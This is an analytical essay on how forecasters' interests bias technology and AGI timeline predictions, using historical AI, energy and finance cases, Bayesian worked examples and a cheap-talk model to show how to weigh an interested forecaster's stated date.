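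The organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which gave AI its name, told the Rockefeller Foundation in their funding request that ten people could make a significant advance in one summer on problems such as getting machines to use language. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, call the forecast wildly inaccurate. They also think it would have seemed the most reliable forecast available at the time, because the people who made it knew the subject best.

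In 1957 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new mathematical theorem. They were speaking to operations research specialists and wanted them to adopt their methods. A computer first beat the reigning world champion in a match in 1997, 40 years later. In 1965 Simon predicted that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. According to Arthur D. Little, Marvin Minsky, one of the Dartmouth organisers, said in 1970 that human-level general intelligence was three to eight years away, but Minsky later disputed the quotation.

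The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in 1965 that the AI methods of the day would soon run into trouble, and they did. Armstrong and colleagues describe his work as very prescient, although he was an outsider. Dreyfus also had a stake in the question, because his philosophy held that human intelligence depends on bodily skills and a sense of context that nobody can write down as rules. The success of rule-based AI would have undermined that position.

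Japan's Fifth Generation computing project led to forecasts about Japan that suited the people making them. In 1983 Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford AI researcher who had helped to found companies in the field, and the writer Pamela McCorduck published a book warning that Japan could come to dominate computing and calling for a national response. The Defense Department began its response, the Strategic Computing programme, the same year and spent about a billion dollars on it over the next decade.

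This fits the later suspicion that some Americans had exaggerated the threat to get money, but an American who simply believed the Japanese planners' promises of intelligent machines would have given the same warning. The error began with those planners, who also had a reason to promise a lot because they needed money from the Japanese government.

### Solar power and scarcity

In 2010 the International Energy Agency, which industrial countries had set up to protect their oil supplies, published a main scenario with about 180 gigawatts of solar panels worldwide by 2024. The world passed that figure in early 2015. Greenpeace, which wanted governments to replace coal and nuclear power with renewable energy, also published scenarios in 2010. The more ambitious one had about 440 gigawatts by 2020. The actual total was over 700, so Greenpeace's scenario was also much too low, though closer than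 the agency's.

The agency has long said that its scenarios show what would happen under particular policies and are not forecasts. That is a fair defence of one year's report, but the agency kept publishing solar figures that were too low for years, and many readers used them as forecasts. Critics suspected loyalty to fossil fuels, but a cautious model that assumed growth would level off could have produced the same error.

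Greenpeace was wrong in the other direction about concentrated solar power, which uses mirrors to heat a fluid that drives a turbine. Even its less ambitious scenario had over 100 gigawatts installed by 2020, when the world actually had about six. Greenpeace wanted both kinds of solar power to succeed, but its figures were too low for one and more than 15 times too high for the other, so a reader could not have worked out from its motive which way to correct them.

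The biologist Paul Ehrlich wanted governments to limit population growth. In his 1968 book *The Population Bomb*, he wrote that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s, whatever anyone did. Famines killed a few million people in that decade, and food production grew faster than the population.

In 1980 Ehrlich and two colleagues bet the economist Julian Simon that the inflation-adjusted prices of five metals would rise over the next ten years. All five fell, and Simon won. Simon opposed population control, so each man's forecast supported his own position. Researchers later calculated that Ehrlich would have won the same bet in about 60% of the ten-year periods since 1900, so the result is weaker evidence than Simon's admirers tend to think.

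### AI forecasts that were too slow

Recent forecasters have more often underestimated AI than overestimated it. In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected forecasts from 169 superforecasters and experts in fields such as AI, climate and nuclear weapons. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the results for the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Four of those 38 were about AI tests, and the table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcome.

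| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

AI systems reached the gold-level result in July 2025. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about one in 43 outcomes given a 2.3% chance will happen, so a single one would be only weak evidence of poor calibration. Four unlikely outcomes out of four are harder to attribute to chance, although they were not independent, because the same improvement in language models raised all the scores.

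The tournament's forecasters were too optimistic about climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 320,000 and the experts 600,000.

In both fields, the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, much like the experts in Tichy's surveys. This made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. Shifting every expert's forecast toward slower progress, to allow for enthusiasm, would have improved the climate forecasts but made the AI forecasts worse.

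The superforecasters had little reason to want slow AI progress, but they were still further off than the experts, so having little stake in the outcome doesn't guarantee accuracy. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and the average individual in either group did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute found no clear relationship between people's accuracy on these questions and their views on long-term risks.

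AI progress later surprised forecasters again. Most biosecurity experts in a study by the Forecasting Research Institute (2025) did not expect AI to match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting until after 2030, but AI did so in early 2025.

These questions concern tests and mathematics, where developers can check a system's answers and train it to improve. AGI, as most forecasters define it, also requires work that is harder to score. The tournament shows that people with no obvious motive can greatly underestimate the pace of AI progress, but it can't show how far off their AGI dates are.

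### Forecasts that help to make themselves true

In 1965 Gordon Moore, then head of research at Fairchild Semiconductor, predicted that the number of components on a chip would double every year for the next decade. In 1975 he changed the rate to every two years. Chipmakers kept roughly to that pace for about four decades, and Moore came to call his law a self-fulfilling prophecy.

A new generation of chips requires new machines, materials and design software from many separate companies. From the 1990s the industry published roadmaps with a due date for each generation. A company that made printing machines for chips had to be ready by that date, or chipmakers would buy from a competitor. The chipmakers expected their rivals to meet the date, so they ordered early. When enough companies planned this way, the new generation arrived more or less on time, and even people who had never heard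 the technical arguments could see that Moore's forecast had come true again.

Armstrong and colleagues asked whether Moore's law would still have held if history had gone differently. They found it hard to think of ways to break it as long as modern civilisation survived, although it may have needed a free market and people who believed in it. Nobody can test how much more slowly chips would have improved without Moore's article.

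Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) compared formulas that differ on whether investment matters. In a general version of Moore's law, the cost of a technology, y, falls at a steady rate over time, t:

y = B × e^(−mt)

In Wright's law, cost depends on cumulative production, x, which is everything that manufacturers have made so far:

y = B × x^(−w)

B, m and w are constants for each technology. Under Moore's law, the cost falls as time passes, whereas under Wright's law it falls only if people keep making more of the technology.

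Suppose manufacturers have made 100 units of a device that costs $100, and each doubling of cumulative production cuts the cost by 20%. A forecaster says the cost will halve within five years. If investors believe this and build enough factories to bring the total to 800 units, cumulative production has doubled three times and the cost is $100 × 0.8³, or about $51. If they don't believe it and the total reaches only 200, the cost is $80. The forecaster looks right in the first case and wrong in the second, despite knowing the same amount in both.

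Environmental campaigners supported generous German subsidies for solar panels in the 2000s. The subsidies increased production, which helped to lower the price. Greenpeace's relative success in forecasting solar power may therefore owe something to campaigners' influence on the outcome as well as to good judgement.

Warnings can have the opposite effect. The forecasting consultant John Vanston writes that the best forecasts often fail to come true because decision makers act to prevent the predicted outcome. A simple count of hits and misses will therefore tend to overrate the forecasts of people who promote a technology and underrate those of people who warn about one. This doesn't excuse Ehrlich's forecast for the 1970s, since he had said that no emergency programme could prevent the deaths.

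Two people might both predict AGI by 2029, one to raise money for chips and the other to win support for a treaty. Their prediction becomes more likely to come true if investors believe the first person, and less likely if governments believe the second. In 2029 both would get the same score, which would depend partly on who had been more persuasive. To judge what each of them knew, a scorer would need forecasts that state how much money developers will have and whether a treaty is in force, as the 1976 fusion plan did for its budgets.

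Supporters' belief in a technology can't make a flawed method work. The Japanese government funded the Fifth Generation project for ten years, but the project did not produce intelligent machines.

### How far interest predicts the direction of error

| Forecaster | What the forecaster wanted | Forecast | Outcome | Did the error favour the interest? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strauss, 1954 | Nuclear power | Electricity too cheap to meter within a generation | Reactors cost far more than planned | Yes |
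| Bhabha, 1955 | Atomic research | Controlled fusion by 1975 | 2022 at the earliest | Yes |
| Simon and Newell, 1957 | Use of their AI methods | Computer chess champion by 1967 | 1997 | Yes |
| Ehrlich, 1968 | Population control | Hundreds of millions starve in the 1970s | A few million | Yes |
| Lovins, 1976 | Efficiency and renewables | US energy use of about 95 in 2000 | About 99 | Barely |
| Feigenbaum, 1983 | An American AI programme | Japan could soon dominate computing | The project ended in 1992 without doing so | Yes |
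| Greenpeace, 2010 | Solar power | At most 440 gigawatts of panels by 2020 | Over 700 | No |
| Greenpeace, 2010 | Solar power | Over 100 gigawatts of concentrated solar by 2020 | About six | Yes |
| Carmakers, 2016 | Investors' confidence | Driverless cars by 2020 | Taxis in a few suburbs | Mostly |

Most of these errors were in the direction the forecaster would have liked. But these cases are famous, and an interested party's mistake makes a better story than a success. In the much larger sample that Fye and colleagues used, forecasts were too late as often as they were too early. The link between forecasters' interests and their errors is probably weaker than the table suggests, and nobody has measured it by recording what each forecaster stood to gain in a large sample.

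There is better evidence that interest affects how optimistic forecasters are compared with their colleagues. Tichy's business experts were more optimistic than academics who also rated their knowledge highly, and in two very different fields the tournament's experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did. Whether the more optimistic group was wrong depended on the technology. Forecasters have tended to expect too much too soon in energy and transport, though solar panels are a large exception. In AI, the error has changed direction since the 1960s.

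A reader who knows only that an executive benefits from predicting that AGI will come early should therefore expect the executive's forecast to be earlier than that of an equally well-informed person with nothing to gain. But the history of other technologies doesn't justify assuming that AGI will arrive later than the executive predicts.

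## Checking a stated timeline against money, private statements and revisions

An executive who benefits from an early AGI date may still believe in it. Readers can look for signs of belief by comparing what the executive tells different audiences, looking at how the executive and the company use their money, and following how the date changes when new evidence arrives. A false date would be awkward or expensive to keep up in these areas. These checks mostly detect strategic misstatement, because people who reach a date through motivated reasoning believe it and will usually repeat it in private and invest accordingly.

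### One forecaster, two audiences

Stock analysts at investment banks publish earnings forecasts for companies and recommendations on their shares, from "strong buy" to "strong sell". The recommendations tend to be too favourable, especially if the analyst's bank has recently helped the company sell shares. Malmendier and Shanthikumar (2014), in *Do Security Analysts Speak in Two Tongues?*, tried to find out whether these analysts mislead investors on purpose or sincerely think too highly of the companies they cover.

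Small investors take stock analysts' recommendations literally, while large investors discount them and react to changes in earnings forecasts. A company's managers like favourable recommendations, but shortly before they announce earnings they prefer low forecasts, which are easier to beat. A sincerely optimistic analyst would therefore publish a high recommendation and a high forecast, while one who wants to please the managers and attract small investors would combine the high recommendation with a low forecast.

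Malmendier and Shanthikumar's 2009 working paper covers 2,484 companies between 1994 and 2002. Among companies that had recently sold shares, analysts whose bank had handled the sale gave an average recommendation of 4.02 out of 5, compared with 3.87 from other analysts. Yet the analysts whose bank had handled the sale forecast earnings seven cents a share lower than the others did.

The two groups might have covered different companies, so the researchers also compared each analyst's recommendation with the same analyst's forecast for the same stock. Among analysts with no tie to the company, more favourable recommendations went with slightly higher forecasts, but the link could have been due to chance. Among analysts with a tie, a recommendation one standard deviation more favourable went with a forecast about 58% more pessimistic, relative to the consensus. The figure was almost the same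 for analysts who had ties to some of their companies but not to others, so the result can't be explained by banks hiring less honest analysts alone.

The habit also lasted. Analysts who had combined a high recommendation with a relatively low forecast did so again for the same stock 84 to 89% of the time, depending on the measure, compared with 9 to 50% for analysts who had not. *The cost of speaking in two tongues* (Xing and Li, 2019) reports that analysts who do this forecast less accurately but are more likely to stay at their firm, so they have little reason to stop.

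A reader can use this test on an AI timeline only when the forecaster has a reason to give two audiences different dates. The head of an AI company may want investors to think AGI is close and lawmakers who are considering licences to think it is far off. If, in the same month, the executive tells investors 2028 and lawmakers "decades away" about the same milestone, at least one group has heard something the executive doesn't believe. A campaigner who privately expects AGI in 2028 might also tell a minister 2035 to avoid sounding like a crank.

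The test can catch misstatement but can't rule it out. Malmendier and Shanthikumar note that an analyst whose recommendations and earnings forecasts are both optimistic may still be exaggerating, because real optimism can outweigh the pressure to lower the forecast. An executive who gives everyone the same early date may be sincere, or may be staying consistent because investors read transcripts of parliamentary hearings.

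People in the same company often say different things, which makes the company's statements harder to compare. In January 2021 Elon Musk told investors he was highly confident that Tesla's cars would drive themselves more reliably than a person that year. Two months later, according to a memo by California's motor vehicle department, Tesla's director of Autopilot software told the department that a public claim by Musk did not match "engineering reality". Investors had therefore heard a more optimistic account than regulators had, but Musk may still have believed his forecast, since he and the director may have disagreed. The memo also records Tesla's explanation that Musk was extrapolating from the rate of improvement, which people can do sincerely.

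Private statements may also be meant to influence their audience. A chief executive who emails the staff an early date may be trying to make them work faster. Hirshleifer, Shi and Wu (2024), in *Do Sell-Side Analysts Say “Buy” While Whispering “Sell”?*, describe stock analysts as torn between informing the public and giving private information to clients, and analysts want to please their clients too. Warnings to investors in official filings are no better a guide to belief, because lawyers list almost everything that could go wrong. A warning that AGI may never arrive is weak evidence of whether the chief executive expects it by 2030.

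### Personal money

After the American housing crash of 2007–2009, many people suspected that bankers had known the market was a bubble but kept selling mortgage investments. Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014), in *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, checked this by looking at the bankers' own homes. They took 400 mid-level managers in mortgage securitisation, the business of bundling home loans into investments, from the attendance list of a 2006 industry conference. They used public records to find every home these managers had bought or sold between 2000 and 2010. For comparison, they did the same for 400 stock analysts who did not cover housebuilders and 400 lawyers who did not practise property law.

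Managers who expected a crash should have sold homes in 2004–2006, or at least avoided buying extra ones. Instead, in 2005 the managers bought about 12 second or more expensive homes per 100 homeowners, compared with 7 among the stock analysts and 8 among the lawyers. They were also the least likely of the three groups to sell a home without replacing it. Over the decade, their housing portfolios returned about 4.5 percentage points less than the stock analysts', after adjusting for age.

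The managers who issued mortgage investments, and had the most to hide if there was a fraud, did worse at buying and selling homes than the managers who bought them. Managers in southern California, where home prices rose and fell much more than in New York, were especially eager to buy homes.

Buying a house is an imperfect measure of what someone believes about house prices, because people also buy houses to live in. The managers could afford more housing because their bonuses had grown. The stock analysts' incomes rose too, but more slowly. Cheng and colleagues couldn't see the managers' other investments, some of which may have been bets against housing. But it would be odd for someone who foresaw a crash to buy a holiday flat and then insure against the crash.

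The study is good evidence against widespread misstatement, but it can't separate motivated reasoning from an honest mistake. People whose bonuses depended on rising house prices may have persuaded themselves that prices would keep rising, and then bought houses.

AI forecasters' finances are harder to interpret. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, told *The Atlantic* in 2025 that he is not saving for retirement because he does not expect the world to be around. This fits his public warnings, but it reflects how likely he thinks a catastrophe is as much as when he expects one. An outsider also cannot check his claim the way Cheng and colleagues checked property records.

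Company shares are also ambiguous evidence of what someone believes about timelines. Founders often hold their shares to keep control of the company, whatever their timeline. In October 2025, current and former OpenAI employees sold $6.6 billion of shares at a $500 billion valuation. People who were sure of AGI within three years might have held on for a higher price, but someone with nearly all their wealth in one company has a good reason to sell some of it under any timeline.

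### Data centres

AI companies and their suppliers spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on chips and buildings. Sarma and colleagues describe such investment as "informed bets by actors with skin in the game". The spending shows that the companies' leaders expect AI to be valuable, but it is much weaker evidence that they expect AGI by the date they give in public, because a data centre can also earn money from chatbots, coding tools and advertising.

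Suppose a company is deciding whether to spend $100 billion. If AGI arrives by 2030, the investment will return $1 trillion, and if it doesn't, ordinary AI products will return $95 billion. With p as the probability of AGI by 2030, the company breaks even when:

p × 1,000 + (1 − p) × 95 = 100

This gives a p of about 0.6%. Even if ordinary products returned only $50 billion, the company would need only a 5% chance of AGI to justify the spending. An executive could therefore approve it while privately thinking the company's public date was almost certainly too early.

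In September 2025, Mark Zuckerberg gave a similar reason for Meta's spending. He said that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that the risk of building too slowly was greater. Someone who is unsure when superintelligence will arrive could sensibly make the same argument, so the spending doesn't show that he is sure.

Spending is also weaker evidence that a company believes its stated timeline when others would bear the loss. If a company builds with borrowed money, or rents from a supplier that has borrowed it, lenders may lose more than the executives who chose the date. An announcement of future spending is weaker evidence still, because it is only a statement until somebody pays. The most informative spending would be a mistake if the stated date were wrong by ten years. An example would be a company that closed profitable products to put all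 its chips into AGI research.

### Interest rates

Financial markets might reveal what investors in general expect. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) argues that if investors expected transformative AI soon, long-term real interest rates (rates after inflation) would be high. People have less reason to save if they expect AI to make them much richer or to kill them, so borrowers would have to offer higher rates to attract money.

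The standard economic rule behind the argument is roughly:

real interest rate = impatience + annual risk of extinction + θ × growth rate of consumption

Here θ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value to people as they get richer. With θ at 1, impatience at 1% a year and consumption growth at 2%, the rate is 3%. If everyone knew that AI was about to raise growth to 30%, the rate would be 31%. An extinction risk of 5% a year would add about five percentage points.

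Chow, Halperin and Mazlish observed in their original essay that 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely in the next 30 to 50 years or markets were badly underestimating how soon it would come.

Low interest rates are stronger evidence against a confident forecast than against a cautious one. Suppose economic growth will either stay at 2% or jump to 30% in ten years. A bond that pays one dollar in 30 years is worth about 41 cents today to someone who is sure of slow growth, which implies an interest rate of about 3% a year. It is worth about a third of a cent to someone who is sure of the jump, because an extra dollar will hardly matter to people that rich. Investors who give the jump a 10% chance should pay 0.9 × 41 + 0.1 × 0.3, or about 37 cents, which implies a rate of 3.4%.

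| Chance of the jump in growth | 30-year real interest rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.4% |
| 50% | 5.4% |
| 90% | 11% |
| 100% | 21% |

A 10% chance of an economic revolution within ten years would thus add less than half a percentage point to real interest rates, too little to distinguish from the effects of government borrowing or central bank policy. The real yield on 30-year US government bonds rose from about 1.5% at the start of 2023 to about 2.5% in late 2025, and AI may or may not have contributed. But a yield of 2.5% is hard to reconcile with most investors being nearly certain of such a revolution.

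Economists also disagree about the rule. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". If growth only gives people more of what they already have, an extra dollar will be worth less to them later. But if AI brings new things worth buying, such as a treatment for ageing, people might save more for them, and rates could fall. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) gives a different reason for high rates. In its model, AI takes over workers' jobs, and each household's share of the resulting income depends on its wealth when AI arrives. Even moderate versions of this assumption raise interest rates substantially beforehand.

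Investors can also be wrong together, as the mortgage managers were. An investor who thinks the market is wrong about AI may have to lose money for ten years before the bet pays off, and would gain nothing if AI caused human extinction. As a result, few investors may try to correct the market's mistake.

Interest rates can't show whether one person's forecast is honest. They reflect the average investor's opinion, and a chief executive who expects AGI by 2029 may sincerely think the average investor hasn't followed AI closely. The executive may also expect AGI to take decades to speed up the economy, in which case low rates wouldn't contradict the forecast.

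### How the date moves

A forecaster's revisions are easier to get than their bank statements. The most useful revisions are those where the evidence changed and the forecaster moved to a date that made their favoured strategy look worse.

Suppose a campaigner for a pause forecasts AGI by 2030, and then progress slows for a year. Perhaps 60% of campaigners who believe their date would publish a later one, compared with perhaps 15% of those who use the date only to persuade people. If the campaigner does publish a later date, the likelihood ratio is 60 / 15 = 4, so a reader who thought the two groups equally likely should now put the chance of sincerity at 80%. If progress speeds up instead and the campaigner moves the date to 2028, the reader learns almost nothing about sincerity, because campaigners in both groups would probably do the same.

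Sentinel, a forecasting group that watches for global catastrophes, is a case of this second kind. In 2026 it moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. Croxton (2026) reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that experts were warning at the time that superintelligence could arrive within a year. An earlier date makes Sentinel's work look more urgent, so the revision is not evidence that the group would accept an unwelcome result. It isn't a sign of bad faith either, because Sarma and colleagues found that surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power had all moved toward earlier dates over five years.

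Bengio's move to an earlier date in 2023 is better evidence of sincerity because it went against his interest in continuing his research. Now that he argues for caution, another move to an earlier date would be weaker evidence. The AI Futures Project, whose warnings are more persuasive with an early date, lengthened its timelines in 2025 before shortening them again. Small concessions deserve less credit than large ones, since a campaigner who moves from 2027 to 2028 loses very little and may gain a reputation for open-mindedness.

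Forecasters may also respond to welcome news faster than to unwelcome news. In Malmendier and Shanthikumar's data, analysts with a tie to a company waited 68 days longer than others before downgrading its stock, but only eight days longer before upgrading it. A reader could compare how quickly an AI forecaster reacted to a disappointing model and to an impressive one.

Postponing a date that has passed or is about to pass is not evidence of sincerity, because the forecaster has no choice. In Musk's forecasts for Tesla, for example, the promised date stayed about a year away. After missing the 2017 date for a drive across the United States, he said in 2019 that over a million Tesla robotaxis would be on the road the next year, and he gave investors another forecast in 2021.

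A forecaster can honestly keep moving a date back. Someone who gives AGI a 7% chance of arriving in each year has an even-odds date about ten years off. If a year passes without AGI or any other news, the even-odds date is still about ten years off, so the forecaster has to move it back by a year. This doesn't excuse repeated misses by someone who claims to be nearly sure. A well-calibrated forecaster who is 90% confident each time would miss three unrelated deadlines in a row only once in a thousand tries. Three such misses suggest misstatement or serious overconfidence, and the dates alone aren't enough to tell which.

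### Sincere forecasts can still be wrong

A forecaster is very probably sincere if they tell everyone the same date, invest as if it were true and revise it in response to unwelcome evidence. The date can still be wrong. The mortgage managers put their savings into houses and were wrong about house prices, which their industry depended on.

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, compared several groups' forecasts with the previous 18 months of AI progress. He reports that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts did better but were still too slow. By his account, company leaders were a little too optimistic, since things they expected in six months tended to take six to 18. Todd's charity encourages people to work on AGI, so the conclusion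 suits him, though he also reports that his own published forecasts were too slow.

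## Adjusting for a forecaster's interest

A forecaster who gains from an early date may also know more about AI than people without a stake, so ignoring the forecast would waste information. But accepting it in full would mean accepting any bias too. A reader can use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, to help decide how much the forecast should count.

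### A worked example

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that AGI will arrive by 2035. The reader asks two forecasters whether it will arrive "soon" (by 2035) or "later". One has no stake in the answer and is right 80% of the time, whether or not AGI arrives by then. The other raises money for an AI company and has a 98% chance of saying "soon" if AGI will arrive by 2035, and a 70% chance of saying it if AGI won't.

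The table shows what would happen in 1,000 such cases. AGI arrives by 2035 in 300 of them and doesn't in the other 700.

| What the reader hears | Cases where AGI arrives by 2035 | Cases where it doesn't | Chance of AGI by 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disinterested forecaster says "soon" | 240 | 140 | 63% |
| Disinterested forecaster says "later" | 60 | 560 | 10% |
| Fundraiser says "soon" | 294 | 490 | 37.5% |
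| Fundraiser says "later" | 6 | 210 | 3% |

Bayes' rule gives the same results from the likelihood ratio:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

A 30% chance of AGI by 2035 is odds of 3 to 7. The disinterested forecaster's "soon" has a likelihood ratio of 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, so the new odds are 12 to 7, or 63%. The fundraiser's "soon" has a ratio of 0.98 / 0.70 = 1.4, so the new odds are 4.2 to 7, or 37.5%. The fundraiser's forecast should still raise the reader's estimate, but by 7.5 percentage points instead of 33.

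A forecaster with no stake can still be less informative than the biased fundraiser. A disinterested forecaster who is right only 55% of the time has a ratio of 0.55 / 0.45, or about 1.2, which would move the reader to just 34%.

The hard part is deciding how biased the forecaster is. Suppose a certain share of fundraisers would say "soon" whatever the evidence, and the rest judge the evidence as well as the disinterested forecaster does.

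| Share who would say "soon" regardless | Likelihood ratio of "soon" | Chance of AGI by 2035 after hearing "soon" |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.0 | 63% |
| 30% | 2.0 | 46% |
| 60% | 1.4 | 37% |
| 90% | 1.1 | 31% |
| 100% | 1.0 | 30% |

A share of 30% would match the gap between the two sides among Spamann's law students, and even that much bias removes about half of the forecast's effect. A reader who is confident that the share is above 60% hardly needs to know its exact size, because the answer stays between 30% and 37%.

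### Forecasts that go against the forecaster's interest

Hearing the fundraiser say "later" lowers the reader's probability from 30% to 3%, a much bigger change than "soon" produces. The fundraiser says "soon" in 784 of the 1,000 cases, so the reader expects it and learns little from it. Weighted by their probabilities, the two possible changes must cancel out, because a reader who could predict which way the conversation would move them on average should have moved already. Here, a 78% chance of going up by 7.5 points balances a 22% chance of going down by about 27.

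*When biased advice is a good thing* (Myers, 1998) applies this idea to foreign policy. When a biased adviser makes an unexpected recommendation, political leaders can learn something that a neutral adviser couldn't tell them. If the most hawkish adviser opposes a war, the case against it is probably strong.

*Media Bias and Influence* (Knight and Chiang, 2008) tested whether voters reason this way about newspaper endorsements. It used surveys of 32,014 people before the 2000 and 2004 American presidential elections, and compared readers interviewed before their newspaper endorsed a candidate with similar readers interviewed afterwards. Endorsements that went against a newspaper's usual leaning changed more minds, and endorsements from extremely biased newspapers had little or no effect.

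According to Nieman Lab (2008), Knight and Chiang estimated that The New York Times had only a 10% chance of endorsing George W. Bush in 2000, so its endorsement of Al Gore had very little effect. Their formula implies that an endorsement of Bush would have changed a rational reader's view of the candidates nine times as much. One of the most persuasive endorsements came from The Denver Post, which backed Gore although they had estimated that it was more likely to back Bush.

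The 3% figure in the AGI example depends heavily on the assumption that the fundraiser has only a 2% chance of saying "later" when AGI is near. If that chance were 5%, the figure would rise to about 7%. If it were 7.5%, the fundraiser's "later" would count exactly as much as the disinterested forecaster's.

How much a forecast of "later" should count also depends on how the bias works. Some biased forecasters will give this unwelcome answer only when the evidence is very strong, so their "later" should count for more than a neutral person's. Others, like the fundraisers in the second table, ignore the evidence some of the time and judge it normally the rest of the time. When one of them says "later", the reader knows that this forecaster looked at the evidence, but the evidence need not have been unusually strong. The reader should therefore go to 10%, as for a disinterested forecaster.

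### What a forecaster with a known bias can convey

The discussion so far assumes that forecasters don't react to being discounted. But a campaigner who knows that readers add five years to every date can name a date five years earlier. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models what happens when both sides anticipate each other. It is the starting point for research on cheap talk, meaning statements that the speaker loses nothing by making and the listener can't check.

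In the standard version, a sender knows the true state, t, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The receiver doesn't know t, hears a message from the sender and chooses an action, y. Each wants to keep a squared loss small:

receiver's loss = (y − t)²

sender's loss = (y − t − b)²

The receiver wants the action to match the state, while the sender wants it to be higher than the state by b, the bias. Both know b.

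To apply this to AGI, let 0 stand for arrival in 2080 and 1 for arrival in 2030, so higher numbers mean earlier dates. The receiver is a minister who wants to plan for the true date. The sender is a campaigner who knows that date and wants the minister to plan for a date five years earlier. Five years is a tenth of the range, so b = 0.1.

The campaigner can't credibly give an exact date. If the minister believed every date, a campaigner who knew that AGI would arrive in 2050 would say 2045. The minister would learn to add five years, so the campaigner would say 2040, and so on. *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* (2025) restates the general result that, in a single exchange, the sender can reveal everything only if b is zero.

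A vaguer message can work. Suppose the campaigner says only "soon" or "late", depending on whether t is above or below a cutoff, c. A minister who hears "late" knows that t is between 0 and c and plans for the midpoint, c/2. After hearing "soon", the minister plans for (1 + c)/2. A lecture published by MIT OpenCourseWare finds the cutoff by asking when the campaigner would be indifferent between the two messages. At that point, the campaigner's ideal action, c + b, must lie halfway between the minister's two responses:

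c + b = ½ × [c/2 + (1 + c)/2]

c = 1/2 − 2b

With b = 0.1, the cutoff is 0.3, which corresponds to 2065. "Late" means 2065 to 2080, so the minister plans for mid-2072. "Soon" means 2030 to 2065, so the minister plans for mid-2047.

The minister can believe the campaigner's message because the campaigner has no reason to lie about which range is correct. If AGI is coming in 2070, the campaigner wants the minister to plan for 2065. Saying "soon" would make the minister plan for 2047, which is too early even for the campaigner, so the campaigner says "late."

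They also help the minister, whose typical error (the square root of the average squared error) falls from about 14 years without advice to about nine with it. But "soon" covers 35 years, so the minister should give little weight to whether the campaigner says 2031 or 2036.

The cutoff has to be above zero, which requires b to be below 1/4. In this example, a campaigner who wanted the minister to be at least 12.5 years too early could convey nothing. A smaller bias allows more detail. The slides for *Lecture 4* (Wolitzky, 2024) show that each range must be 4b longer than the one before it, so three messages are possible only if b is below 1/12, or about four years here. With these squared losses, the campaigner also does better when the messages are more informative, so a reputation for bias hurts both sides.

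Real forecasters don't know when AGI will arrive, and nobody knows exactly how biased they are. Some may want readers to believe the earliest possible date whatever the truth is, just as every job applicant wants to seem as good as possible. If so, no date is too early for them to claim, and a date they give without evidence tells readers nothing about when AGI will arrive.

### Forecasters who share interests and evidence

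Readers usually hear from more than one forecaster. If ten fundraisers said "soon", and each forecast were independent evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.4, the combined ratio would be 1.4¹⁰, or about 29. That would raise the reader's probability from 30% to 93%. But fundraisers face similar pressures, read the same papers and talk to each other, so they tend to make the same mistakes.

A standard formula in statistics gives the number of independent forecasts that would be as informative as n correlated ones:

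effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here r is the average correlation between the forecasters' errors. The formula comes from the variance of an average, which falls in proportion to n if the errors are independent but much more slowly if they are correlated. For ten forecasters with a correlation of 0.8:

10 / (1 + 9 × 0.8) = 10 / 8.2 ≈ 1.2

Ten fundraisers therefore count as about 1.2 independent ones. As a rough approximation, the combined likelihood ratio is 1.4^1.2, or about 1.5, so the reader should end up at 39% instead of 93%.

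Adding more people from the same group barely helps. The effective number of forecasters cannot exceed 1/r, where r is the correlation between their errors, so at a correlation of 0.8 a thousand forecasters would count as no more than 1.25 independent ones. Adding one equally good forecaster whose errors were unrelated to the group's would raise the effective number from 1.2 to 2.2.

Nobody seems to have measured this correlation for AGI dates. If it were 0.5 within each group, the 59 safety leaders and the 339 experts who first joined LEAP would each count as about two independent forecasters. The LEAP experts come from several professions, so their errors might be less correlated. If the correlation were 0.2, the panel would count as about five independent forecasters. So a large survey is valuable mainly for the variety of its members.

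Park and Squintani (2024), in *The Choice of Political Advisors*, study a leader's choice between an adviser with similar views, whose information is imprecise or overlaps with the leader's own, and a more biased adviser with independent or more precise information. Neither is always better. A safety researcher who wants a second opinion on timelines might learn more from a chip manufacturer than from another safety researcher, even though the manufacturer wants to sell chips.

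Counting people correctly doesn't remove a bias they all share. If ten executives each name a date five years too early because they need investors, their average is also five years too early.

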